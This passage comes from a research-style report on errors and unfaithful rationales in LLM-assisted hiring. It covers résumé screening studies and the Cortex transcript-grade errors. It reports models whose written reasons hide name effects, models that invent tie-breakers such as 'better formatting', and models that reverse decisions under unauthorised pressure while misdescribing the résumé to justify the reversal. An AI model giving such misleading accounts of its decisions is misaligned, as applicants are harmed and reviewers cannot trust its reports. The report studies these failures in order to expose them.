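Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows why the test needs an irrelevant edit. Small open models answered questions by choosing among short encyclopedia profiles, then named a fact missing from a profile they had ruled out. Rastogi added a sentence stating that fact to the profile and asked again, then did the same with an unrelated sentence of similar length. In one set of about 380 cases, there were 25 in which the model chose the edited profile after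 the named fact was added but not after the unrelated sentence was. The reverse happened in 7 cases, and the two edits gave the same result in the rest. The stated reason therefore seemed to have some influence, although a second group of models showed no clear difference (10 cases against 6).

The unrelated sentence had its own effect. In a larger set with six profiles per question, there were 36 cases where it drew the model to a profile only when added to the one the model had ruled out, and 9 where it did so only when added to one the model had not mentioned. Without the unrelated sentence as a control, Rastogi might have credited the named fact with changes that almost any added sentence could produce.

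The test can also misjudge a reason when an applicant has two shortcomings. If the nurse's licence had also lapsed, and the model rejected anyone who lacked either requirement, correcting the supervision alone would not change the decision. Supervision would look irrelevant even though the lack of it was enough for rejection. The tester would have to change both facts together to discover this.

### Influences that rationales leave out

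The clearest evidence of incomplete rationales in hiring comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

With a simple prompt, the instruction kept the gaps close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, location and description of its culture, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed those gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

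Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or gender, using keywords and a second model, and found none. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out extended reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name flipped the decision on 63 résumés, and the reasoning mentioned the applicant's race or gender in none of those cases. Some of the flips may be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. But chance doesn't explain the gap in average interview rates, and neither does the written reasoning.

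The prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so the size of the gap may differ in real screening. The finding that the rationales didn't reveal discrimination probably applies more widely. An employer who searched them for signs of it would have found none, even in the cases where the name changed the outcome.

One explanation is that the model settles on an answer and then writes an excuse for it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue for a different account, in which the name nudges the reasoning as the model writes it. They took prompts from Karvonen and Marks and gave them to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They chose eight résumés on which its answers varied and generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each résumé under each of four names. They then cut each piece at every sentence and let the model continue afresh, which allowed them to estimate a sentence's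 influence:

effect of a sentence = chance of "yes" just after it − chance of "yes" just before it

This separates sentences that affect the decision from those that only accompany it. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified made rejection much more likely. Mentioning a skill unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often lowered the applicant's chances too.

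Sentences that helped an applicant tended to appear somewhat more often under Black female names than under White male names. In a statistical model of the decisions, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of race and gender. The pattern was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. This estimate comes from one small AI model and a few selected résumés, and this kind of analysis can't rule out that the sentences partly reflect a leaning the AI model already had.

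If Macar and colleagues are right, the reasoning really does help produce the model's decision, and the bias comes from which true facts the model mentions. "Has held more senior roles" may be accurate for every applicant with the same résumé but appear more often under some names than others. A reviewer who reads one rationale would find nothing false in it. To detect the bias, the reviewer would have to count how often each point appears across many rationales for matched résumés.

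Luo and colleagues propose preventing hidden influences instead of trying to expose them. They ask a model for an answer and an explanation, use a second model to delete every fact that the explanation doesn't cite as a reason, and put the shortened question to the first model in a new conversation. If the explanation doesn't cite gender as a reason, the second answer can't depend on it, provided the deletion is complete.

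In a test on 100 questions about pairs of people, written to elicit social stereotypes, the method halved the number of hidden influences for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce them for a smaller model, which gave different facts as its reasons each time it answered. The method is also risky in hiring, because if the first rationale leaves out the nurse's four months as acting ward manager, the method deletes them and the final decision doesn't take a real qualification into account.

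Telling a model to ignore an influence may make its explanations less transparent. In another test, Luo and colleagues added a remark hinting at one answer to a factual question. When the hint changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer, the explanations scored 0.225 out of 1 for acknowledging it. When the researchers also told the model to disregard the user's opinion, the hint still changed some answers, but the score fell to 0.019, meaning the explanations almost never mentioned the hint.

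### Plausible reasons for either decision

An unsound reason is harder to notice than a missing one because the text looks complete. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies models that rank summaries, uses the term "rationalization bias" for cases where models systematically produce explanations that persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision.

In the stereotype questions, Luo and colleagues counted 25 unsound factors for Qwen3.5-27B, about twice as many as hidden ones. Their cut-off compares each fact with the others in the same question, so some of the 25 may have had a small effect that the explanations overstated. Deleting uncredited facts doesn't address unsound factors, because the explanations credit them. Combining deletion with a method that breaks each question into separate sub-questions lowered the count to 12.

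In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) shows that models readily write reasons for decisions they did not make. Veldanda gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law, each in two versions with different names or descriptions. Each prompt included the outcome, and the model only had to justify it. Veldanda then asked the same model to justify the opposite outcome in the same scenario, and obtained a usable comparison for 396 of 400 pairs, with the other four lost to technical errors. A recruiter therefore can't treat a convincing rationale as evidence for the decision, since the model could probably have written one for the opposite decision too.

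Veldanda's main claim, that models explain decisions differently to different groups, has weaker support than the headline suggests. The two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 30 words, and all eight measures of length, tone and style showed statistically significant differences. But these were absolute differences, which can't be negative, so ordinary variation in wording counts as disparity whichever group it favours.

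When Veldanda kept track of the direction of each difference, only four of 25 comparisons were significant. Women received explanations that averaged 17 words longer than men's and made more distinct points. Muslim applicants received explanations with fewer distinct points and slightly harder language than Christian applicants did. The differences between racial minorities and White applicants were small and not significant. Nobody rated whether the explanations were better or worse for the reader.

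### When the decision changes and the résumé does not

Some bad rationales contradict the file. Roy and colleagues compared assessments of the same résumés before and after someone pressed for a different outcome without the authority to do so. In the 2,191 cases where this pressure went against the model's original decision, they looked for new inconsistencies among the decision, the stated reasons, the résumé and the screening rules.

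| Model | New problems where the decision reversed | New problems where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 42 of 42 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 24 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 19 of 19 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 609 |
| Total | 93 of 93 | 8 of 2,098 |

The perfect score in the middle column is less surprising than it looks, because the résumé and the legitimate rules had not changed. A sound justification for the original decision could not also support its opposite, so the model had to either misdescribe the résumé or misapply the rules, or give reasons that contradicted its new decision. In one example, the model first rejected a candidate and marked a requirement "not met", then recommended shortlisting the same candidate and marked that requirement "met".

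The eight problems in the last column are rare (0.4%), but checking only the decisions would miss all of them. An employer might record that the system had resisted the pressure and keep a false assessment on file.

These results are fairly encouraging for a reviewer, because comparing the rationale with the résumé and the rules has a good chance of exposing a decision that improper pressure reversed. The same comparison would not have exposed the name effects that Karvonen and Marks found. A borderline résumé contains true reasons for and against an interview, so a rationale for either decision can be consistent with both the résumé and the rules.

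### The case that explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that much of this research looks for failures. Many tests plant a misleading cue and check whether the explanation mentions it, but these tests become less useful as models improve and the cues stop misleading them. Changing one feature at a time can also miss how features interact, and artificial edits can produce cases that would never occur, such as a medically inconsistent patient record.

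They propose judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Their test shows a second model, the predictor, one case and the first model's answer. The predictor then guesses the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

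If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has delivered 6 of a possible 20 points, a gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, with five predictors. The cases came from existing data on subjects such as heart disease, income and whether an employee was likely to leave, so their combinations of features were realistic. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Explanations improved prediction for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%, which is direct evidence that rationales can be informative.

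A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger, and the advantage held even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own decision-making that an outsider lacks. However, most of the benefit was available from another model's guess at the reasons. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's.

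Even the leading models' explanations misled every predictor in about 7% of cases. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

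Social bias doesn't seem to explain most of the misleading cases. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues think models mainly have trouble describing how they weigh the most relevant facts. That suggests a recruiter should be careful about trusting a rationale's account of how much experience or a degree counted, and about assuming that a name had no effect because the rationale doesn't mention it.

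These findings are compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks. A gap of 10 points between two groups can leave about nine decisions in ten unchanged. A predictor who trusted the rationale and ignored the name would usually be right, so the explanation would score well on average and still omit an influence that decided some people's applications. Mayne and colleagues say that such an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases. The gain they measured also varied by subject, from 43% for predicting diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas, and they did not test hiring decisions.

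### Using a rationale as a list of claims

A rationale is still useful because it contains specific claims, such as "two years of supervision, three required", that a recruiter can check against the documents.

Checking a stated reason against the source document can catch many errors. Rastogi found that in about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile given to the model contained that fact. Anyone who had read the profile could have spotted the error. Those were small models answering encyclopedia questions, so the rate for résumés may be quite different. In hiring, an equivalent error would be rejecting an applicant for lacking a licence that the résumé lists.

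A recruiter reading one rationale usually can't test whether the stated reason affected the decision. The vendor or an auditor can test this on a sample of applications, and can also test whether features that no rationale mentions had an effect. Without such tests, an employer can't use rationales that never mention names or night shifts to show that neither affected the decisions.

The same caution applies to feedback for applicants, regardless of what explanation the law entitles them to. In the invented test, a nurse who believed the stated reason and gained two more years of supervision would have raised their chance of being shortlisted only from 30% to 32%.

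## What happens when errors reach a hiring decision

In autumn 2025, a software tool showed some American hospitals the wrong grades for medical graduates applying for residencies, the paid posts in which new doctors learn a specialty. The case is unusually well documented because Thalamus, the company behind it, had already published a description of how the tool worked and then answered the complaints in public.

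The tool is part of Cortex, Thalamus' software for reviewing applications. Residency applicants send their documents through ERAS, the national application service of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). From July 2025, every residency programme that used ERAS could use Cortex for free. The AAMC says that Cortex cuts reviewers' screening time by an average of 50%.

Cortex's summary page shows each applicant's grades for core clerkships, the supervised hospital placements medical students complete in fields such as surgery and psychiatry. Programmes have had fewer numbers to compare since 2022, when the first part of the main licensing exam became pass/fail. Clerkship grades are hard to compare because schools use more than 40 grading scales. An average school gives honours to 30% to 40% of students in a core clerkship, but one school gives them to 99.9%.

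### How Cortex read a transcript

Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) describes these steps:

1. Cortex receives the transcript as a PDF. If the file contains machine-readable text, the software copies it. If the file is a scanned image, a language model transcribes it.
2. The software discards any transcription with too few characters, since a very short result suggests an unreadable scan.
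3. A language model picks out the course names and grades. The methodology calls this model "GPT-5o-mini", presumably meaning OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.
4. The software matches the courses to seven core clerkships. If a school gives a single grade for a group of clerkships, that grade appears under each of them.
5. The software calculates a percentile by comparing the applicant with others from the same school who took the clerkship in the same period.

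When Cortex can't determine a grade reliably enough, it shows a "View Transcript" link instead. This fallback works for an obviously unreadable scan, but not when the model misreads an "H" for honours as a "P" for pass, because nothing marks the grade as unreliable and Cortex displays it.

The percentile can magnify such an error. Thalamus places each grade at the midpoint of the group of students who received it:

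percentile = share of students with a lower grade + half the share with the same grade

In the methodology's example, 80% of students pass and 20% fail, which puts a pass at the 60th percentile and a fail at the 10th. Misreading one pass as a fail would move a student down by about 50 points. The methodology also defines the percentile as the share of students with the same grade or lower, which would put a pass at 100. A reviewer using that definition would misread even a correct percentile.

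### Ten reports and a 99.3% accuracy rate

Complaints began within days of the season opening on 24 September. In *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), published on 6 October, Thalamus acknowledged a small number of reports of wrong grades. It told programmes to verify grades against the official transcript and noted that they could hide the extracted grades. It also advised applicants not to contact programmes about their transcripts.

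Ten days later, Thalamus published a fuller account, *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), which lists 10 reported inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries and puts accuracy after the fixes at over 99.3%. For the fixes, Thalamus ran each affected transcript through three OpenAI models. It also began extracting grades from a second document, the school's written evaluation of the student, and compared both sets of results with a validation set of about 20,000 grades. The update gives no accuracy figure for the weeks before the fixes, when programmes were already reading applications.

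An accuracy of 99.3% per grade is less reassuring per applicant. If each applicant has seven grades and errors are independent,

chance of at least one wrong grade = 1 − 0.993⁷ = 4.8%.

That is about 480 applicants in every 10,000. The number falls if errors cluster, as they would on a badly scanned transcript, and could be as low as 70. Many applicants have fewer than seven grades, since only 57% of the schools Thalamus sampled had a core clerkship in neurology. With six grades, the chance is 4.1%.

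Even so, the ten reports probably cover a small part of the errors, because an error is reported only if someone compares the displayed grade with the transcript and tells the company about the difference. Thalamus also corrected errors that its own checks found, but does not say how many.

The errors probably fell unevenly too. According to the methodology, transcripts from international schools are more likely to be low-quality photocopies, handwritten or scanned at an angle, which are the conditions Thalamus blames for the wrong grades. When the safeguards worked, these applicants avoided a wrong grade but had only a link where other applicants had a grade and a percentile.

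### Text recognition or hallucination

Thalamus attributes the errors to variations in optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of an image into text, and says that "AI hallucination" was not the cause. In its methodology, published less than three weeks earlier, Thalamus said that a language model performed the OCR on scanned transcripts. The two explanations overlap because a language model that transcribes a blurred grade can use the surrounding text to produce a likely one, much as it fills a gap in a résumé.

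The methodology presents this use of context as an advantage over older OCR programs such as Tesseract, and reports that it made transcription much more accurate. But it also warns that the system may "misinterpret, over-generalize, or fabricate structure from ambiguous transcript data". If the word "Honors" is smudged, an older program might return nonsense that a reviewer would recognise as a failure, while a language model is more likely to return a real grade that may be wrong.

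Thalamus hasn't published the scans or the text the model produced from them, so nobody outside the company can tell which kind of mistake occurred. It also doesn't say whether the errors tended to raise or lower grades. The AAMC still describes the grade extraction simply as OCR, so an applicant who reads its page on AI would not learn that a language model was involved.

### Did the wrong grades change any decisions?

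Thalamus says that faculty had found the right grade in the official documents in every case it investigated, and that it has no evidence of any effect on interviews. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of these cases came to light when someone checked the documents, and a reviewer who relied on the summary page would not have noticed an error to report.

The company has better arguments. Programmes could not filter, sort or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades. By mid-October only about 10% of programmes had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants, although GradPilot's *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants* puts the share at about 30% for the whole first cycle. The summary page didn't cover more advanced placements, which gave reviewers another reason to open the transcript or the school's evaluation. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed,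 Krane and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes Cortex as a way to organise information that produces no rankings or final decisions, but it reports on a panel that included a speaker representing the AAMC.

These points make widespread harm unlikely, but some harm is still possible. A reviewer could glance at a failing grade and move on to the next applicant. According to Thalamus, an earlier, 2024 version of the methodology listed "analysis of grades without manual review of a transcript" as a key feature. If Cortex halves screening time, some of the saving probably comes from reviewers leaving some transcripts unopened.

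Applicants couldn't catch the errors because they couldn't see the extracted grades. Thalamus chose not to email all applicants, saying it wanted to avoid unnecessary panic. It contacted those involved in the reported cases and briefed 190 medical school representatives in a webinar on 14 October. Two days later it apologised to those who would have wanted a wider announcement.

It also promised a portal where applicants and schools could see and confirm the extracted grades, due to open for the season beginning in July 2026. There is no sign that it has opened. AAMC's *What You Need to Know About the 2027 ERAS® Application Season* does not list it among the changes, and a long presentation that Thalamus (2026) gave to radiology programme coordinators in August does not mention it, though it covers several features for applicants. Neither document is presented as complete, so the omissions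 are only weak evidence that the portal is late or abandoned.

An independent audit would help settle how many grades were wrong. GradPilot, which helps applicants with their essays, mentions a peer-reviewed audit in *The Laryngoscope*, a journal for ear, nose and throat specialists, and says it found persistent errors. But GradPilot gives no authors, date or error rate. Until the audit can be traced, it remains unconfirmed, and the only available accuracy figures are the company's own.

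### Choosing between two résumés

Researchers can study decisions more directly by inventing applicants, because they then know who should have been chosen. Castleman and colleagues started with 186 real job advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met every requirement of a given job. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so that one candidate in each pair had all the other's qualifications and at least one more. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different names, awards or memberships, where the correct result was a tie.

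Nine models judged the pairs. The first two results columns below show ranges because two models wrote the résumés. The last column covers equally qualified candidates for a nurse practitioner job.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Called a tie between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 84% |
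| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 99% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing the better candidate in 96% of pairs, averaged over easy and hard ones. When the candidates were only one qualification apart, which Castleman and colleagues think is common for competitive jobs, it missed the better one in 7% to 13% of cases. Its developer and others have since released newer models, which may do better, as the larger and newer models in the study generally did.

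In most of these mistakes, the model called a tie when one candidate was better. This accounted for 93% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors, and it chose the weaker candidate in the other 7%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. Llama 3.3 70B's near-perfect score on ties is less impressive because it also called a tie in many pairs where one candidate was plainly better.

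An unnecessary tie does little harm if a person then reads both résumés. But if the software has to fill a fixed number of interview places, something else must break the tie. When models chose between equally qualified candidates, their written reasons sometimes acknowledged the tie and then cited a difference that did not exist, such as "better formatting". A recruiter would have to compare the two résumés to discover that the reason was false.

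These tests are easier than real screening, where one applicant may have more experience and another a better degree, with no simple rule for choosing between them. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real résumés from an online forum, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average. They warn that errors in close cases could lead employers to reject thousands of qualified people, but they inferred this from the error rates and the volume of applications and did not observe any rejections.

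The models in this experiment had the full résumés. If they had worked from summaries, the summaries could have left out the one qualification that separated the candidates, such as a nurse's four months as acting ward manager. A tie would then be the correct answer based on the summaries, and using a more accurate model to compare the candidates would not help the nurse.

### When every candidate is recommended

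In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat and Qwen2.5-32B, to act as recruiters for software engineering posts. Each model read nine completed 216-item personality questionnaires and rated each candidate "strongly recommend", "recommend with reservations" or "not recommended". None of the 81 ratings was "not recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended all nine candidates. Such generosity might seem to make wrongful rejections less likely.

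Models may still be able to reject a candidate, since this study may not have included an obviously bad one. Language models wrote eight of the nine sets of answers, with instructions to impress the recruiter. Fu and Shi treated the ninth set as the employer's preferred answers, and seven of the nine models recommended it only with reservations. The study used one questionnaire and no résumés, and ran each model only once per candidate. In a follow-up with two human volunteers, GPT-5-chat gave both the middle rating, so it did not give everyone the top one.

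A lack of recommendations to reject wouldn't protect applicants. An employer with ten interview places and 200 recommended applicants still has to turn down 190. If 50 of the 200 have the top rating, "recommend with reservations" amounts to a rejection, and the reservation may rest on a single unsupported claim in the summary.

### Summaries that vary with the applicant's name

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models summarise equivalent résumés differently depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender. They added names typical of Black or White women or men, and in some versions also awards, clubs and volunteering that suggested the same background. They then generated summaries with six models, all of which now have successors: GPT-4o, Command-R, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

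Programs scored each summary for reading ease, reading time, positive or negative tone, subjectivity and how favourably it portrayed the person. Seshadri and colleagues compared the average scores for matched résumés and counted how often they differed by a statistically significant amount. Up to 20% of comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference, compared with 3% between genders. Mixtral 8x7B had the most significant differences by race, at about 17% of comparisons on average, and Command-R had none.

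The 20% is a share of statistical tests, not of applicants who got a worse summary, although Seshadri and colleagues come close to the second reading when they write that, in the worst case, about 20% of the remaining candidates could be depicted less favourably. Each test covers many summaries and can detect a small average difference that no recruiter would notice in a single case. Their worst case also uses the versions with added activities, so some of the variation may come from what the résumés contained. The measures do not show whether any summary was wrong, but a separate exercise with HR staff suggested that differences of this kind can affect which summary a recruiter prefers.

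The same study found much larger effects at an earlier stage, when software selects which résumés people will see. It tested four embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how closely a résumé matches a job advertisement. Changing the name on a résumé to one typical of another race or gender pushed it out of the top five about 46% of the time. Swapping one name for another from the same group had a similar effect, so prejudice can't be the whole explanation.

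Formatting also affected the rankings. When the researchers replaced the line breaks in a résumé with single spaces, Mistral's model dropped 73% of its top five. Many of the résumés were artificial and very similar, which would make the rankings unusually unstable, and the effect was weaker among real résumés from a public collection. But many applicants for the same job have similar records, and when a lot of people apply, a trivial change can decide who gets through.

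### One wrong line near a cut-off

Whether an error changes an outcome depends on how close the applicant is to the cut-off. Suppose the hospital scores applicants out of 100 and interviews everyone with at least 74. Suppose also that leaving out the four months as acting ward manager lowers a nurse's score by five points.

| Score from an accurate summary | Score after the omission | Result |
|---|---|---|
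| 90 | 85 | Interviewed either way |
| 76 | 71 | Loses the interview |
| 60 | 55 | Rejected either way |

Every step after the omission may be correct, so the score, rationale and summary will be consistent with one another, and a reviewer can find the omission only by checking the résumé.

The number of interviews lost this way depends on how many applicants are just above the line. Suppose four applicants for the post have true scores between 74 and 78, and each has a 5% chance of an error that lowers their score by five points. On average, 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 applicants per vacancy would wrongly lose an interview, or one for every five vacancies. Most of the errors in the hospital's summaries would not change who got an interview, so a manager who checked a few of them could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the errors were harmless.

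A cut-off also turns a small loss into a large one. Five points out of 100 may be a fair value for four months in charge of a ward, but the nurse who scored 76 loses the whole opportunity. When reviewers use their own judgement instead of a fixed score, the threshold is less sharp, and the effect of an error depends partly on how much weight they give the software's output.

### Why wrongful rejections stay hidden

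Errors that favour an applicant have a good chance of being caught, because each later stage of hiring checks the people who passed the earlier ones. If a summary lists a qualification that a nurse doesn't have, the interviewer may ask about it, the referee may not confirm it, or the hospital may find no record of it in the licensing register. Even if the nurse gets the job, colleagues will eventually notice what the nurse can't do.

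A rejected applicant goes through none of these checks. The employer never learns how well they would have done, and it usually has performance records only for the people it hired. If those people do well, the screening looks successful, even if the employer turned away better candidates. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, is known only for the people an earlier decision selected.

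Applicants seldom see the summary, so they also have little evidence of an error. A rejection doesn't suggest one, since most people who apply for a competitive job are rejected. The nurse at 76 would probably assume that other candidates were stronger, and the employer's file would support that assumption.

The Cortex errors were unusually easy to detect. Each grade had a single right answer, the official transcript was one click away, and medical schools had an interest in protecting their students. The file also went to many programmes, any of which might notice a mistake. A summary of a nurse's career has no single right answer to check it against, and it may exist in only one employer's system.

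There is very little documented evidence of people losing jobs because of errors in generated text. In the Cortex case, wrong grades reached reviewers, but no named applicant has been shown to have lost an interview because of one. Castleman and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues measured how models treat test résumés, and no employer acted on the results. Lawsuits against vendors may eventually make real hiring files public.

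Few such rejections are known, but that is weak evidence that they are rare, since few would be known even if they were common. The experiments make it reasonable to expect some, particularly where many similar applicants compete for a few places and nobody rereads the rejected files. We can't estimate how many from the experiments, because we would need to know the error rate of a particular employer's summaries, how its applicants were spread around the cut-off, and how often someone opened the original document before deciding.

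## Asking for output that can be checked

A recruiter will probably open the original document more often if the generated text shows where to look. Whether the text does this depends on what the employer or vendor asks the model for, such as separate facts instead of a paragraph, or a quotation to support each claim. These choices also affect which errors the model makes.

### Extracted facts or prose

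Prose can show how facts are connected, for example that the nurse's four months as acting ward manager fell within a longer post as charge nurse. But a sentence like that contains several claims, and a reviewer has to separate them before checking any. In a form with one fact per field, the claims are already separate.

In the strictest kind of extraction, the model identifies source text by line number instead of writing it out. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of hospital guidelines and asked models to return only the numbers of the lines that answered a question. Ordinary software then fetched those lines, so no invented wording could appear. This worked better than asking models to copy the relevant sentences, and the fetched lines contained up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers.

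The guarantee covers only the wording, so a model can still pick the wrong lines or miss one that matters. When Ive and colleagues asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, precision rose but the answers systematically left things out. Line numbers also worked less well in long, wordy documents than in short protocols. Converting a two-column résumé from PDF to text can also put a job title and its dates on different lines.

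A form that the model fills in its own words has no such guarantee, and long files make it less reliable. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on business documents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.9% accuracy on documents of up to 10 pages to 27.9% on those of more than 50, and general-purpose models often stopped before the end of long lists. The test comes from a vendor whose own product ranked first, so the rankings deserve some caution.

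### One verdict or a finding for each requirement

Roy and colleagues compared six output formats on the same applications. For each of 14 jobs, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then made 14 variants of it that lacked one to three required qualifications or had one to three preferred extras. Four models judged each of the 210 résumés 20 times. For the three formats that give a single result per résumé, they counted the jobs in which the average result moved in the right direction.

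| Model | Pass/fail, one requirement removed | Grade of 1–5, one removed | Score of 0–100, one removed | Pass/fail, three removed | Score of 0–100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

Scores were generally the best way to separate stronger résumés from weaker ones. With Nemotron-3-Ultra, removing three required qualifications lowered the shortlisting rate in only 2 of the 14 jobs, but lowered the average score in all 14.

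The measure is somewhat biased towards scores. Any fall in the average score, however small, counts as a correct response, so a score that changed at random would appear to respond correctly in about half of the jobs. Pass/fail results often can't change. For example, a résumé that already passes every time can't pass more often when it gains a preferred qualification, which helps explain why such additions changed pass/fail results in at most 29% of jobs.

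A score that moves in the right direction can still be a poor basis for a decision. Removing a software engineer's required database experience lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 8 with MiniMax-M3 and 4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Removing the required experience of automated testing raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated score by 2 points. The cut-off that best reproduced each model's own pass/fail answers ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer that changed models and kept its old cut-off would unknowingly apply a different standard.

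When a model compares candidates, the order in which they are presented can affect the result. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it came first, these two chose it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best in last place and worse the closer it was to the top. An employer can run a pair in both orders and accept only a result that holds in both. But four candidates have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so testing every order is impractical for long lists.

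The remaining format asks the model to label the evidence for each qualification "present", "absent" or "unclear". All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but they detected only 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the required qualifications that had been removed. Some of these misses may reflect ambiguous edits, since the human experts who compared the résumés agreed with the intended order in only 80% of their judgements. Separate findings still do not guarantee accuracy, but a recruiter can check each one against the résumé.

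### A "not stated" answer

A form that accepts only "yes" or "no" forces the model to guess when the résumé doesn't give the answer. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues say the characteristic failure on densely packed forms is inventing a value for a blank field, and their test requires an explicit empty value instead. An unrelated test with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), also distinguishes an explicitly empty field from one the model left out. Developers can then count invented values and omissions separately.

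Models have trouble telling "no" from "not stated". In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) used three differently worded prompts to extract the same 17 facts from 6,500 hospital discharge summaries. The permitted answers were "yes", "no" for an explicit denial, and "not documented" for a fact that was not mentioned. Of 24,523 disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

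The difference between "no" and "not stated" matters in hiring because "no" may justify a rejection, while "not stated" should lead to a question. One remedy is to require a quotation for "no" as well as for "yes". A model can support "no" by quoting "I haven't worked in intensive care", but it has nothing to quote if the source document doesn't mention the subject.

Models given the option to say that they lack enough information don't always use it. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 medical exam questions and replaced the right answer with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models tested differed considerably in how often they chose it, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. The test is imperfect because the questions still contained enough information for an expert to know the original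 answer, which was no longer on the list.

The option can also make models abstain too often. When Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. Without the extra option, the models got about 66% of the abandoned questions right. Guessing would give 50%, so if the models either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about a third of them:

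share known + half of the rest = 0.32 + 0.34 = 0.66.

Adding an "Unknown" option had little effect on multiple-choice questions, so the problem may be smaller when a model only has to find a date in a résumé. Someone can correct an unnecessary "not stated" by spending a minute with the file, but if the employer treats it as a "no", the option will harm qualified applicants.

### What an exact text match catches

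A quotation gives a reviewer a short passage to read, and software can check whether the passage exists:

1. The model supplies a claim, a quotation, and the document and page it came from.
2. The software removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, extra spaces and the shape of quotation marks, from both the quotation and the page.
3. It searches the page for the quotation as one unbroken string.
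4. If the search fails, it flags the claim or sends it back to the model.

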